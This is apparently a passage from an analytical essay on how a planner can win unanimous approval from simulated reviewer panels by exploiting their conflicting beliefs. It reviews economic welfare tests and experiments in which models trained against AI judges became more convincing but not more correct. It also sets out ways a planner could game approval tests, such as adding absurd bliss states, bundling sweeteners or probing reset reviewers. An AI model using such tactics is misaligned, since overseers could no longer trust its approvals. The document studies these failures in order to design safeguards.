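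A planner can therefore get every reviewer to approve a future that fails all three standards. Both reviewers would reject the port if they averaged their beliefs or pooled their evidence. If they were fully informed, at least one would always object, but both would object only if the company abandoned the project, which each thinks is 10 percent likely. That estimate may be right, so a planner would need luck or better information than the reviewers have to produce a plan that both will regret.

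As with the dry aquifer, the planner can also increase the loss in the unlikely state without losing any votes. If each reviewer lost 6 from an abandoned project, she would still expect a net gain of 0.8 − 0.1 − 0.6 = +0.10.

Adding towns also increases the number that lose. Suppose ten towns must close their harbours, and each town's reviewer assigns a probability of 0.8 to her own town getting the port, 0.1 to abandonment, and 0.1 to the other nine towns combined. All ten reviewers expect +0.6 and approve. At most one town will gain, so at least nine reviewers will regret their votes. If we average their beliefs, each town has a 9 percent chance of getting the port, and each reviewer expects −0.82.

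### What one accepted plan reveals

So far, the planner has known everyone's probabilities, but it can manage with less information, as Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) show in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* with a theorem about a bookmaker. Suppose some people accept a trade that no single belief would make them all prefer. A bookmaker who knows their values and that they accepted the trade, but not their probabilities, can design a further bet that at least two of them will want. She needs their probabilities only to decide the size of the bet. Because everyone involved strictly prefers the bet to not betting, she can charge a fee and make a certain profit.

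In the port example, an observer can tell from the two votes alone that the first reviewer thinks her town is more than 50 percent likely to get the port. The second reviewer thinks the same of her own town, so she must think the first town is less than 50 percent likely to get it. Both will therefore accept an even bet on whether the port goes to the first town. With stakes of 1, the first reviewer expects to gain 0.6 and the second expects to gain 0.8, so both would still accept the bet if they were charged a sizable fee.

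The theorem applies only to money, and to people who each care only about their own wealth and do not enjoy risk. It also assumes that before the new bet, nobody's wealth depends on the state. If some shared belief would justify the original trade, people's acceptance of it does not show that their beliefs differ, and the bookmaker has no bet she can rely on.

The proof shows how to construct the bet. Gilboa and colleagues imagine "automated bookies" that watch trades and quickly offer new ones, but add that, fortunately, the theorem does not provide a practical way to profit from disagreement. A planner with a simulated panel would have some advantages over these bookies, because it writes both the first proposal and the second and can test as many as the designer allows.

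### What the planner needs

To construct such a plan deliberately, a planner first needs enough freedom in what it can propose. The port works because it makes each town's outcome depend on an event the reviewers disagree about. Any plan that has conditional clauses or leaves an important choice to somebody else offers similar opportunities. But if the planner could propose only policies that affected all the reviewers alike, it could not let one gain what another lost.

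The planner also needs some knowledge of the reviewers' beliefs, which is easy to get from simulated people. To find the probability a reviewer gives an event, the planner can ask her to vote on a small plan worth 1 − *q* if the event happens and −*q* if it does not. The plan's expected value to her is her probability minus *q*, so she approves exactly when her probability is above *q*. The planner starts with *q* at 0.5, moves to 0.75 if she approves or 0.25 if she refuses, and so on. Each vote halves the range of possible probabilities, so seven votes determine hers to within one percentage point. For ten states, 63 votes would be enough.

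A real person might get tired or wonder why she was getting such odd proposals, but the operator of a simulation can reset the reviewer after each vote so that she never sees a pattern. In practice the search would take more than seven questions, because a model's answers are not always consistent. A planner that ran on the same model as the reviewers might be able to predict their answers without asking.

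Finally, the planner benefits if the reviewers do not treat each other's approval as a warning. Morris, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information*, considers two people who have different priors about an event and who may each have private information. Each will bet on or against the event if the odds are good enough, but will refuse both bets over a range of odds in between. In an invented example, a reviewer who thinks the event 70 percent likely might pay at most 0.60 for the ticket, in case the seller knows something, while a reviewer who thinks it 40 percent likely might ask for at least 0.50. The planner could then take only 0.10 from the pair instead of nearly 0.30, and if both reviewers were a little more suspicious, they would not trade at all.

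This caution depends on knowing that there is an opposing side. If a reviewer sees a proposal to close some harbours as a question about shipping, she has no reason to ask why the other town is so keen on it.

### Search without intent

A planner can get spurious approvals without trying to exploit anyone. If it generates candidate plans at random and proposes those the panel approves, it will get mostly spurious approvals if those are more common than sound ones.

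Suppose that 1 candidate in 1,000 wins spurious approval and 1 in 10,000 wins sound approval. Out of 100,000 candidates, 100 pass for conflicting reasons and 10 pass for good ones, so about 91 percent of the approved plans (100/110) are spurious. The panel looks very strict because it rejects almost 99.9 percent of candidates, but the spurious share depends on how the two rates compare. A stricter panel lowers that share only if it rejects a larger fraction of the spurious plans than of the sound ones. For half of the approved plans to be sound, a further test would have to catch 90 of the 100 spurious plans without rejecting any of the 10 sound ones.

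A toy model with invented rates suggests how spurious approvals could outnumber sound ones. It keeps the two reviewers' beliefs about the port and has the planner generate plans at random. In each state, each reviewer has a 10 percent chance of an outcome worth +1 and otherwise gets −1, independently of everything else. A reviewer approves exactly when she gains in the state she thinks 80 percent likely, so 1 plan in 100 gets approval from both.

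No single belief supports both votes if each reviewer loses in the other's favoured state and at least one of them loses in the third. This has probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.80, so about four fifths of the approved plans depend on the reviewers' disagreement. If both reviewers had favoured the same state, they would also have approved 1 plan in 100, but their shared belief would have supported every approval. One therefore cannot tell from the approval rate whether the reviewers favour the same state.

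The result depends on good outcomes being rare. If each outcome had a 50 percent chance of being good, only about 19 percent of the approved plans would have no belief that supported both votes. This share would also be lower if the reviewers tended to like the same outcomes. A planner that works on problems where most changes make somebody worse off is closer to the case where good outcomes are rare.

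Ranking the candidates by approval can give worse results than choosing among them at random. Suppose the planner also has a plan to repair both harbours, worth +0.3 to each reviewer in every state. If it proposes the plan that reviewers rate most highly, it will choose the port, which scores +0.6 with each. But the repairs are worth a combined 0.6 in every state, while the port is worth a combined 0 in two states and −2 in the third. Each reviewer's estimate gives most weight to the state in which she wins, so a plan that amounts to a bet between them scores well with both. A planner that looks for the strongest approval will tend to find such plans even if it has no concept of a bet.

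### Experiments with several AI judges

In related experiments, an AI system learns or selects answers that several AI judges will accept. Unlike the reviewers, these judges are all meant to assess the same thing.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) comes closest to testing a panel with vetoes. Zhou trained small language models on school mathematics problems and rewarded them when a judge without the correct answers accepted their work. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72 to 94 percent, but the share of correct answers stayed at about 20 percent. Zhou then gave the models' answers to judges from three model families and counted an answer as accepted only if all three accepted it. Before training, all three judges accepted 44 percent of the wrong answers. After training, they accepted 65 percent on average over three runs, and 55 percent in the run with the smallest effect.

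The judges unanimously accepted 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if their errors had been independent. Training directly against the unanimous panel did not solve the problem. The problem also appeared without training, when a system generated several answers and kept the one that scored best.

Averaging the judges' scores does not work much better. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, rewarded a model according to how confidently four language models, including itself, judged its answers to be correct. The model's mathematics improved at first, but with longer training its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, because it had learned to write in a way that most of the judges endorsed. When the model was its own only judge, its answers came to include assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct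 answer".

The judges on a panel can also share a bias against correct answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models to answer factual questions or reply that they didn't know. The judges doubted answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, and a strict majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct training answers of this kind. The trained models then refused to name 85 to 95 percent of the former capitals they had been able to name, including some that never came up in training.

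Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a theory of how search makes such errors worse. In their model, each judge's score is the true quality of an answer plus an error. A system generates *K* answers and picks the one with the highest average score. If the errors are roughly normal, the average score overstates the quality of the chosen answer by at most

√(2 × V × ln K)

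on average, where *V* is the variance of the panel's average error. (This leaves out any bias that applies equally to all the answers.) If each judge's errors have variance σ², then *V* is σ² divided by the number of independent judges that the panel is worth. For the ten judges that Hossain and colleagues studied, that number was about 3.5, so the limit is about 1.15σ for a search over 10 answers and 2.0σ for a search over 1,000. More judges would help a little, but even an unlimited number with the same correlation would leave it at 1.7σ. Afrin and Shihab also prove that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error they all share, since the same scores would result if the answers really were that good.

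In their tests on real models, which used 320 mathematics problems with up to 32 answers to choose from, panels of five judges picked a correct answer about 3 percentage points more often than single judges did. Choosing by the lowest of the five scores, which comes closest to giving each judge a veto, did not clearly beat choosing by the average. The model that wrote the answers got only about 3 percent of them right, so these results may not carry over to stronger systems.

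Afrin and Shihab credit a 2024 study by Coste and colleagues with showing that combining several reward models (models trained to predict human preferences) makes them harder to exploit. But Eisenstein and colleagues had reported in 2023 that combining models does not remove errors they all share. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) therefore recommends testing whether answers that fool one judge also fool the others, rather than relying on how well the judges agree.

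None of these experiments tests conflicting beliefs. They use questions with one right answer, or a single standard of quality, so a judge who differs from the others has made a mistake or has a different bias. The port is approved because its reviewers' forecasts conflict, so some of the remedies would not stop it. Penalising plans on which the scores differ would not affect the port, because both reviewers give it +0.6. Zhou reduced the acceptance of wrong answers from 72 to 1 percent by making the judge commit to its own answer before assessing the one it was shown. The port's reviewers would still approve it if they wrote down their forecasts before reading the proposal.

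The experiments support one part of the argument, that a search for approval finds whatever a panel will accept, including things that none of its members should accept. That the search would also find bets between reviewers is still an inference. To test this directly, researchers could give simulated reviewers different recorded forecasts, let a planner search for plans that they all approve, and compare each plan's value under the reviewers' own beliefs with its value under their averaged belief. If the gap widened as the planner searched more candidates, but stayed small in a second panel whose members shared one forecast, the planner would be winning votes by exploiting the reviewers' disagreement.

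## Tests that a unanimous approval can be put to

Both coastal towns voted for the port, but no single forecast would have persuaded them both. A designer who acts on unanimous votes therefore needs a further test of whether the group should prefer a plan that every member prefers. Economists have proposed several. Most of them were writing about financial markets, where a regulator decides whether willing parties may trade, so applying their tests to simulated panels is an inference.

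### Counting only agreement about probabilities

Gilboa and colleagues, in their paper on the duel, respect unanimity only where members' beliefs don't conflict. Their *restricted Pareto condition* requires the group to be indifferent between two plans if all its members are indifferent between them and agree on the probabilities of the outcomes. By their theorem on averaging, a group that maximises expected value meets this condition exactly when its belief is a weighted sum of its members' beliefs, with weights that add up to 1, and its values are a weighted sum of their values.

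A condition about agreed probabilities surprisingly also settles what the group believes about disputed events. The proof starts with an event that everyone thinks is 50 percent likely. Everyone is indifferent between a plan that brings *x* if the event happens and *y* if it does not, and a plan that does the reverse. The group must be indifferent too, so it must also think the event is 50 percent likely. Now take two events, *E* and *F*, that each member finds equally likely, even if members disagree about how likely. One can construct a third event whose probability, for every member, is the average of the probability that *E* happens and the probability that *F* does not. Everyone thinks this third event is 50 percent likely, so the group must too, and must therefore find *E* and *F* equally likely. The group's probability for any event thus depends only on its members' probabilities for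 that event, and a similar argument shows that the relation is linear.

The theorem puts almost no restrictions on the weights. Some can be 0 or even negative, so a group that copies one member passes the test. Harsanyi gave further conditions that make the weights on values positive, and Mongin did the same for the weights on beliefs.

To apply the condition, a designer must know the probability each reviewer assigns to each outcome. The reviewers' probabilities have to match exactly, so the condition does not cover a vaccine programme that one reviewer thinks is 80 percent likely to work and another thinks is 81 percent likely to work. In such cases, the unanimous vote neither binds the group nor counts against the plan.

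### Finding one belief that could justify every vote

A later paper by Gilboa and colleagues introduces No-Betting Pareto, which allows disagreement about probabilities. A plan passes if every reviewer it affects prefers it given her own beliefs, and if there is some single belief, which nobody has to hold, under which they would all prefer it. A plan affects a reviewer if she cares about the difference between it and the present course in at least one state.

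Two of their examples show what the test accepts and rejects. In the first, Ann and Bill each bet a dollar on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. Ann puts the probability at two thirds and Bill at one third, so each expects to turn $1 into $1.33. The bet fails the test because no single probability would make both of them want it. Ann would want it only if the probability were above one half, and Bill only if it were below.

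In the second, Agnes has an idea for a company that will earn $10 million if it succeeds and lose the $1 million invested if it fails. She thinks success is 90 percent likely but does not want to risk her own money. Barry, who runs a venture capital fund, thinks success is only 30 percent likely, but he will put up the million for half the profit. He expects to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million, and he would invest at any probability above one sixth. Agnes gains if the company succeeds and loses nothing if it fails. Both would accept the deal whether they used her estimate or his, so it passes. The restricted Pareto condition does not apply, because they disagree about the chance of success.

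Gilboa and colleagues also prove that one can run the test without looking for the shared belief. A shared belief that supports the plan exists exactly when, for every choice of weights that add up to 1, the weighted average of the affected reviewers' values is above 0 in at least one state.

*Belief-Consistent-Pareto Dominance* (Qu, 2017) proves a related theorem using an imagined game that also explains this theorem. A defender of the plan picks a state, a critic picks an affected reviewer, and the defender's score is that reviewer's gain in that state. If both pick at random, the defender's probabilities over states amount to a belief, and the critic's probabilities over reviewers are the weights. By the minimax theorem, the defender has a single random strategy that wins on average against every reviewer if and only if she can answer each of the critic's strategies with a state that wins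 on average.

If the critic weights the two men in the duel equally, their average value is −2 whoever wins, so the defender has no answer. If the critic gives the traditionalists in the bridge case a weight of *w*, the average is 3 − 6*w* if the community is transformed and 1.2*w* − 0.2 if it is barely touched. The first is positive when *w* is below one half and the second when *w* is above one sixth, so at least one is positive for any *w*. The defender therefore always has an answer, and the bridge passes.

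No-Betting Pareto is practical because a designer needs only the votes and the reviewers' values, and the calculation is easy. Gilboa and colleagues imagine a regulator who makes the parties to a large financial deal present the possible states, what each party stands to gain or lose, and a single belief under which nobody would expect to lose. A designer could similarly require a planner to submit such a belief with every proposal.

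But the belief can be one that all the reviewers reject. Gilboa and colleagues defend this leniency by pointing out that when people disagree, some of them must be wrong, so all of them might be. In their example, Amy's probabilities for three states are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and Bruce's are 0.3, 0.325 and 0.375. They both prefer a plan that is also better under a third belief, with probabilities 0.325, 0.375 and 0.3. This belief is not a mixture of theirs, because it makes the second state likelier than the third, which neither of them thinks. Yet its total variation distance from each of their beliefs is only 0.075, so it would be odd to dismiss it as unreasonable.

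Qu gives an example where the leniency seems excessive. Alice and Bob bet on the filling of a pillow. If it is goose down, they sell the pillow and gain $30 each. If it is ordinary feather, Alice loses $100 and Bob gains $10. If it is polyester, Alice gains $10 and Bob loses $100. Both think goose down is 10 percent likely, but Alice gives polyester 80 percent and Bob gives feather 80 percent, so each expects to gain $1. The bet passes No-Betting Pareto because both would want it under a shared belief that goose down was, say, 70 percent likely, even though they agree on 10 percent. Qu therefore requires the shared belief to keep every probability on which the reviewers agree. With goose down fixed at 10 percent, their combined expected value under any shared belief is 0.1 × 60 − 0.9 × 90 = −$75, so at least one of them must expect a loss.

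### Trying every member's belief on everyone

A stricter test counts a plan as an improvement only if every reviewer would prefer it under every reviewer's beliefs. Crès and Tvede (2018), in *Regulation of trades based on differences in beliefs*, attribute this test to Gayer and co-authors (2014). For *n* reviewers, a designer pairs each of the *n* beliefs with each of the *n* sets of values and checks that all *n*² expected values are positive. Because expected value is linear in probability, a plan that passes also has positive expected value for everyone under any mixture of the reviewers' beliefs.

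Mongin and Pivato report a theorem by Alon and Gayer about a group that considers a set of beliefs and judges each plan by the belief under which it does worst. Such a group respects this kind of unanimity exactly when its values are a weighted sum of its members' values and every belief in its set is a mixture of its members' beliefs.

Agnes and Barry's deal passes this test too, but one pessimist can change the result. Suppose they promise a lawyer a fixed fee if the deal goes ahead. She thinks it has only a 10 percent chance of success, but she prefers the deal because she gets paid whether or not it succeeds. By her estimate, Barry would expect 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 1 = −$0.4 million, so the deal now fails the test. A panel of a thousand simulated reviewers will probably include someone with an extreme forecast about almost anything, so the test would block most plans that involve risk.

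### Adding up gains and losses

The remaining two tests use the group's total. *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) starts with a bet between two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, about another pillow. Joe was 90 percent sure the filling was natural, and Bob was 90 percent sure it was artificial. The loser would pay the winner $100, and the winner would spend $50 to replace the pillow, which they had to cut open to check. Each expected to gain 0.9 × $50 − 0.1 × $100 = $35. But the $100 only moves from one to the other, so together they lose the $50 spent on the new pillow, whatever the filling is.

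Brunnermeier and colleagues count as reasonable any weighted average of the members' beliefs that fits the overall statistics on which everyone agrees. One plan is *belief-neutral inferior* to another if its expected total value is lower under every reasonable belief. The designer must choose how much weight each person's values get. A second version avoids this choice by calling a plan *inefficient* if, under every reasonable belief, some alternative would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. The alternative can differ from belief to belief. Under Joe's belief, for example, Bob could give Joe $80. Joe would have $80 instead of an expected $35, and Bob would lose $80 instead of an expected $85.

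Adding up gains and losses can reveal a mistake that No-Betting Pareto misses. Brunnermeier and colleagues discuss motorists who know how often accidents happen but expect them to happen to other people. Suppose, similarly, that a panel reviews a plan to scrap the flood defences of a hundred villages. Each village saves 1, but loses 20 if it floods. All the reviewers know that exactly ten villages will flood, but each thinks her own has only a 1 percent chance of flooding. Each therefore expects a gain of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and approves, although the villages together will lose 10 × 20 − 100 = 100. The plan still passes No-Betting Pareto, because everyone would want it if there were no floods. The belief-neutral test rejects it, because ten villages flood under every mixture of the reviewers' beliefs.

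Brunnermeier and colleagues describe a version of the pillow story in which comparing expected totals gives no verdict. Bob is now 90 percent sure that the pillow is poisonous, and destroying a poisonous pillow would be worth $100 to society. The bet's expected total is then +$85 on Bob's belief but −$35 on Joe's.

Averaging both beliefs and values, as Raiffa recommended, always gives a verdict because it uses a single mixture of the members' beliefs. Here, an even mixture makes the expected total +$25. If both methods put the same weights on people's values, averaging agrees with the belief-neutral test whenever that test gives a verdict, because the averaged belief is one of the mixtures the test checks.

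A designer still has to justify the choice of mixture. In an example from *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, a reform is worth +30 to both Ann and Bob in a good state and −70 in a bad one, so its expected value is positive only if the good state is more than 70 percent likely. Ann finds probabilities of 60 to 80 percent plausible for the good state, and Bob finds 20 to 30 percent plausible. Neither can conclude that the reform is worthwhile. But a group that adopted Ann's highest probability, 80 percent, would value it at 24 − 14 = +10. The paper proposes that a group should keep a set of beliefs. For each pair of plausible probabilities, one from Ann and one from Bob, the set would include at least one mixture of the two.

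### The duel, the bridge and the town

The table applies all five tests to three earlier cases. The totals are for two reviewers, or for two camps with equal weight.

| Test | What a designer must know | Duel | Bridge | Town on the aquifer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted Pareto | Votes and probabilities of outcomes | Does not apply | Does not apply | Passes |
| No-Betting Pareto | Votes and values | Fails | Passes | Passes |
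| Every member's belief | Beliefs and values | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Belief-neutral total | Beliefs, values and how to compare people | Fails (−4) | Passes (+0.08 to +0.72) | Passes (+0.18) |
| Averaged beliefs and values | Beliefs, values and how to compare people | Fails (−4) | Passes (+0.40) | Passes (+0.18) |

The duel fails every test that applies to it, except that its result on the second version of the belief-neutral test depends on what else the men can do. If they can only fight or go home, then on some mixtures of their beliefs the duel is not inefficient. At a probability of 0.85 that the first man wins, for example, he gains from fighting, so going home would make him worse off. If they can also compensate each other, the duel is inefficient on every mixture, because they could share the 4 they save by not fighting.

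The bridge passes No-Betting Pareto because everyone would approve if they all put the probability of transformation between 1/16 and 1/4. It fails the test that applies each member's belief to everyone, because on the modernisers' belief the traditionalists' expected value is 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −2.6. The camps' combined value is 0 if the community is transformed and +0.8 if it is barely touched, so their total expected value is positive on every mixture of their beliefs. On the averaged belief, however, that total is the sum of +1.40 for the modernisers and −1 for the traditionalists.

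The belief-neutral result for the bridge also depends on the weights. If the traditionalists had more than about 51 percent of the weight, the total would be negative under the modernisers' belief and positive under the traditionalists', so the test would be inconclusive. A designer who wants to protect each camp from large losses should therefore not rely on totals alone. But the strict test would also block a bridge that causes the traditionalists no loss if their own forecast is right.

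The town passes every test, although the two surveys together prove that each reviewer will lose 4. A and B both put the probability of a dry aquifer at 0.18, so every mixture of their beliefs also gives 0.18.

### Identical beliefs, different evidence

No test that uses only the reviewers' beliefs and values can solve this, however it combines them. Suppose two other reviewers have the same beliefs and values as A and B but have read nothing. One has always doubted that snowmelt could reach the aquifer, and the other has always doubted that the river could. The test must treat the two panels alike, even though A and B together have proof that the aquifer is dry and the other two have only conflicting prejudices. To tell the panels apart, a designer has to ask where the beliefs came from.

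Mongin and Pivato show that several later proposals, including Alon and Gayer's and one that lets people hold sets of beliefs, have the same weakness. They reduce to the ordinary ex ante Pareto principle when people have identical values. Brunnermeier and colleagues mostly set private information aside, on the grounds that it would not lead rational people with a common prior to trade. That is reasonable for a market, where people can take an offer to trade as a warning, but A and B each vote for the same town without learning why the other wants it.

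Other economists have restricted the Pareto principle to plans that everyone prefers, where that shared preference is common knowledge. Mongin and Pivato report that even this version leads to an impossibility theorem, since the group can satisfy it only if its members share a prior on the events that are common knowledge. This restriction would not have stopped the town either, because if both reviewers know that A's survey covers snowmelt and B's covers the river, they also know that each will approve no matter what her survey reports.

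Pivato and Tchouante avoid the problem by settling whose welfare counts separately from what the group should believe. For the first question, they apply the Pareto principle only to events on which people with very different beliefs almost perfectly agree. Their example is a distant digit of an unknown number's decimal expansion. Two people may disagree about the number's size, but if their beliefs are reasonably smooth, both will give its thousandth decimal about a 10 percent chance of being 7. Ordinary private evidence does not produce such agreement, because a survey showing that an aquifer is nearly empty gives no information about the last digits of its volume.

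This is enough to prove that the group's values must be a weighted sum of its members' values, and it places no restriction on the group's beliefs. The group can therefore pool the surveys and reject the town. The town's success does not depend on any distant decimal, so the result does not apply to it directly and cannot serve as a test of ordinary plans. It does give a designer a reason to add up people's values without also averaging their beliefs.

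Their answer to the second question is less helpful. They also consider plans with only two possible outcomes, where everyone agrees which outcome is better. If the group respects unanimity about such plans, and everyone maximises expected value, the group's belief must be a weighted average of its members' beliefs. A group that also accepted this condition would put the chance of a dry aquifer at 18 percent and build the town.

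### Whether a test can be consistent

Crès and Tvede also object that any regulator that bans bets must treat similar cases differently. They propose three requirements. A regulator should allow trades among people who share a belief. If it allows several separate trades of this kind, it should also allow them together. And if it allows two unrelated trades together, it should allow each of them alone. They prove that only a regulator that allows every trade the parties want can meet all three.

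They add two people to the bet on the oil price. Cai shares Ann's belief and will have $2 if the price is high but only 10 cents if it is low. Djal shares Bill's belief and is in the opposite position. Both dislike risk, so Cai gives Ann $1 if the price is high in return for $1 if it is low, and Djal makes the reverse trade with Bill. Each pair shares a belief, so the regulator allows both trades, first separately and then together. But a bet between Ann and Bill and an insurance deal between Cai and Djal could produce the same payments. By the third requirement, the regulator must allow Ann and Bill to bet even if Cai and Djal leave.

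No-Betting Pareto and Gayer's test both violate the second requirement. Each insurance deal passes both tests separately, but the package fails because no shared belief would make it acceptable to both Ann and Bill. The belief-neutral criterion violates the second and third requirements on one interpretation, and all three on another.

For a panel, giving up the second requirement seems to do little harm. The test will then reject some harmless packages, but the planner can submit their parts separately. The third requirement is also more questionable than it looks. Ann and Bill took on risks that Cai and Djal badly wanted to get rid of. Once Cai and Djal have gone, only a disagreement about oil is left to justify the payments.

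Crès and Tvede also report an objection by the economist Darrell Duffie that observers cannot separate beliefs from tastes. In the duel, the first man gives victory a probability of 0.85 and death 0.15. Another man might think the two equally likely but care 1.7 times as much about everything in the state where he wins and 0.3 times as much in the state where he dies, so that he values victory at +1.7 and death at −1.5. He would vote exactly like the first man on every plan, because for both of them victory contributes +0.85 to the expected value and death −0.75. If both duellists were like him, they would share a belief of one half, each would expect +0.10 under that belief, and the duel would pass No-Betting Pareto.

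A designer who has only the votes therefore cannot know whether the duel should pass. She can ask simulated reviewers for their probabilities directly, but the experiments on simulated people suggest that the answers may not match what drives their votes.

### Testing the voting rule

A designer can also test the procedure instead of the plan. Nakada and colleagues judge voting rules by how often each voter gets the result she wants. They call a rule *robust* if, under every belief in a chosen set, at least one voter gets her way more than half the time. If a rule is not robust, then under some belief in the set, no voter would do worse with the reverse rule, which always makes the opposite decision. If the set contains every mixture of the voters' own beliefs, robustness amounts to belief-neutral efficiency in the choice between a rule and its reverse.

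A voting rule is robust over a set of beliefs exactly when the voters can be weighted so that their weighted average success rate exceeds one half under every belief in the set. If the set contains every possible belief, the only robust rules are weighted majority rules that never produce a tie.

A unanimity rule with three or more voters can give every voter her way less often than another rule would. Suppose that each proposal pleases two of three reviewers and displeases the third, and that each reviewer is equally often the unhappy one. The veto then blocks every proposal, so each reviewer gets her way only a third of the time. Under the reverse rule, every proposal would pass and she would get her way two thirds of the time. This measure counts every result equally, while a veto is supposed to prevent severe losses, so a designer may still want a veto even though it can halve how often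 reviewers get their way.

### What a planner that knows the test can do

If the planner knows which test its proposals must pass, No-Betting Pareto is the easiest to satisfy with a bad plan. Gilboa and colleagues point out that one could add a state in which the plan brings everyone "eternal bliss". For example, the planner could promise both coastal towns free ports if somebody perfects cold fusion before construction begins. Neither reviewer thinks this is possible, so the promise doesn't change what either expects. But there is now a belief under which both towns gain, so the plan passes.

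The planner might also find such plans by accident. In the earlier toy model of random search, about 80 percent of the approved plans had no supporting belief, so they would have failed No-Betting Pareto. Suppose we replace the third state with a hundred unlikely ones that together have the same 10 percent probability. The reviewers still approve 1 plan in 100, but a plan now fails the test only if both reviewers gain in none of the hundred states. The share that fails drops to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.30. A more detailed description of the world can therefore weaken No-Betting Pareto.

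Qu's version blocks the cold-fusion promise if both reviewers give it a probability of exactly 0. But if one says 0.001 and the other 0.002, they disagree, and the shared belief can then give that event any probability, including one near 1. A designer could prevent this by keeping each probability in the shared belief within the range of the reviewers' answers.

Tests that use only mixtures of the reviewers' beliefs are harder to exploit in this way, but a plan can still pass them by promising a large enough payoff. Suppose both duellists give a probability of 0.001 to some astonishing event that would make the plan worth 5,000 to each of them. Under either man's beliefs, the expected value for each is now at least −4.10 × 0.999 + 5 = +0.90, so the duel passes every test except restricted Pareto, which still does not apply. The calculation is correct if the event really has that probability.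 But a planner that searches thousands of strange events will tend to find those whose chances the reviewers overestimate, so a designer may have to limit how much any very unlikely outcome can count.

A planner can also get a bad proposal approved by combining it with a good one. If it offers each duellist a gift worth 4.2 only if they fight, each man's expected gain is at least 0.10 whichever man's belief is used, and the package again passes every test that applies. Yet the gift without the duel would give each man 4.2 for certain. The tests miss this when they compare a plan only with the present course. The second version of the belief-neutral test also considers other alternatives, but someone has to propose them, and a planner trying to get the duel approved is unlikely to suggest the gift alone.

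Finally, the planner may itself be able to write the list of states and outcomes. Suppose it describes the duel as a single outcome, "the quarrel ends in a fair fight". Each man values this at +0.10 because he expects to win. With only one state, nobody disagrees about its probability, so the duel passes all five tests, including restricted Pareto. A designer can guard against this by having someone other than the planner write the list, and by asking each reviewer separately what she expects to happen if the plan goes ahead. The second safeguard would reveal the duellists' disagreement, because each would name himself as the survivor.

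## Sharing evidence and forecasts before the vote

A designer who asks each duellist what he expects will find that the two men disagree. The men could also hear each other's answers before they vote. Whether this ends a false agreement depends on what they exchange and why they disagreed.

### Votes, probabilities and facts

Evaluator A surveys the snowmelt and evaluator B surveys the river. Each approves the new town whatever their survey finds. If each knows what the other's survey covers, each can predict the other's vote and learns nothing when it is announced.

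Announcing probabilities solves the problem. A gives a dry aquifer a probability of 0 percent if she found snowmelt and 18 percent if she did not. When she says "18 percent", B can infer that there is no snowmelt, and since he already knows that there is no river water, the aquifer must be dry. A reaches the same conclusion from his 18 percent. Hearing the same figure from each other moves both from 18 to 100 percent, and they change their votes.

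The inference works only if each reviewer knows what the other has read. If B thought that A had also read the river survey, he would take her 18 percent as confirmation and keep his vote.

For other plans, votes are enough. In the port example, suppose both towns' reviewers began by thinking the three states equally likely, and each then received a letter about the company's intentions. Each letter independently names the actual state with probability 0.8 and each of the other two with probability 0.1. A reviewer whose letter names her own town expects +0.6 and approves. With any other letter she expects −0.8 and refuses. When the first reviewer hears that the second approves, she can infer that the second letter named the other town. Taking both letters into account lowers her expected value to −0.06, so she withdraws her approval. The second reviewer does the same.

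### What common knowledge rules out

A theorem in *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) explains the difference between the port and the town. If two people have the same prior, and their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal.

To prove this, suppose both people's probabilities are common knowledge and the first person's is 0.7. She then gives 0.7 in every possibility consistent with their common knowledge, whatever she has seen, so her average over all those possibilities is also 0.7. The second person's probability must equal the average over the same possibilities, calculated from the same prior, so it is 0.7 too.

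The converse is false because people can hold the same beliefs without having common knowledge of them. *Agreeing to Agree* considers such cases. In the town example, A and B were in that position when both privately held an estimate of 18 percent.

The same averaging works for votes. If it is common knowledge that everyone approves a plan, each reviewer's expected value is positive when averaged over the possibilities still open. These averages all use the same belief, which is the common prior updated on what is common knowledge. Everyone therefore expects to gain under a single belief, so the plan passes No-Betting Pareto. The duel and the port fail that test, so reviewers with a common prior cannot keep approving either once their approval is common knowledge. They can keep approving the town through any number of rounds of voting, because it passes.

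The best-known result of this kind is the no-trade theorem, which the economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey published in 1982. It concerns traders with a common prior who have already made every mutually beneficial trade, including trades for insurance. If they then receive private news, that alone cannot make it common knowledge that they all expect to gain from a further trade. This is because an offer to trade is evidence of what the other side has learned, and each trader has to take that into account.

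Reviewers who vote in isolation get no such warning. To use these theorems, a designer would have to announce the votes, let everyone vote again, and repeat this until nobody changes her mind.

### When probabilities do not carry the evidence

In *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982), Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis studied two people with a common prior who take turns stating their probabilities, each updating on what the other has just said. Their *Rational Dialogues* (2023) restates the earlier result that such a dialogue always ends, with the two people in agreement.

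Agreement can take a long time. For any number of rounds, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis can construct an example in which two people repeat the same conflicting figures until they agree in the last round. The repetition is informative because each person learns that her last statement did not change the other's estimate. A designer who stops a discussion because nobody has changed their figure for several rounds may therefore stop it too early.

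Two agents can also agree on a forecast without reaching the conclusion they would have reached by sharing their evidence directly. Chu and Shen (2026) give an example in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*. One agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the supplier delivered. Both types are equally common, so each agent puts the probability of a match at 50 percent, whichever type it has seen. They exchange these estimates, agree, and learn nothing, although sharing the two facts would show whether the delivery matches the order.

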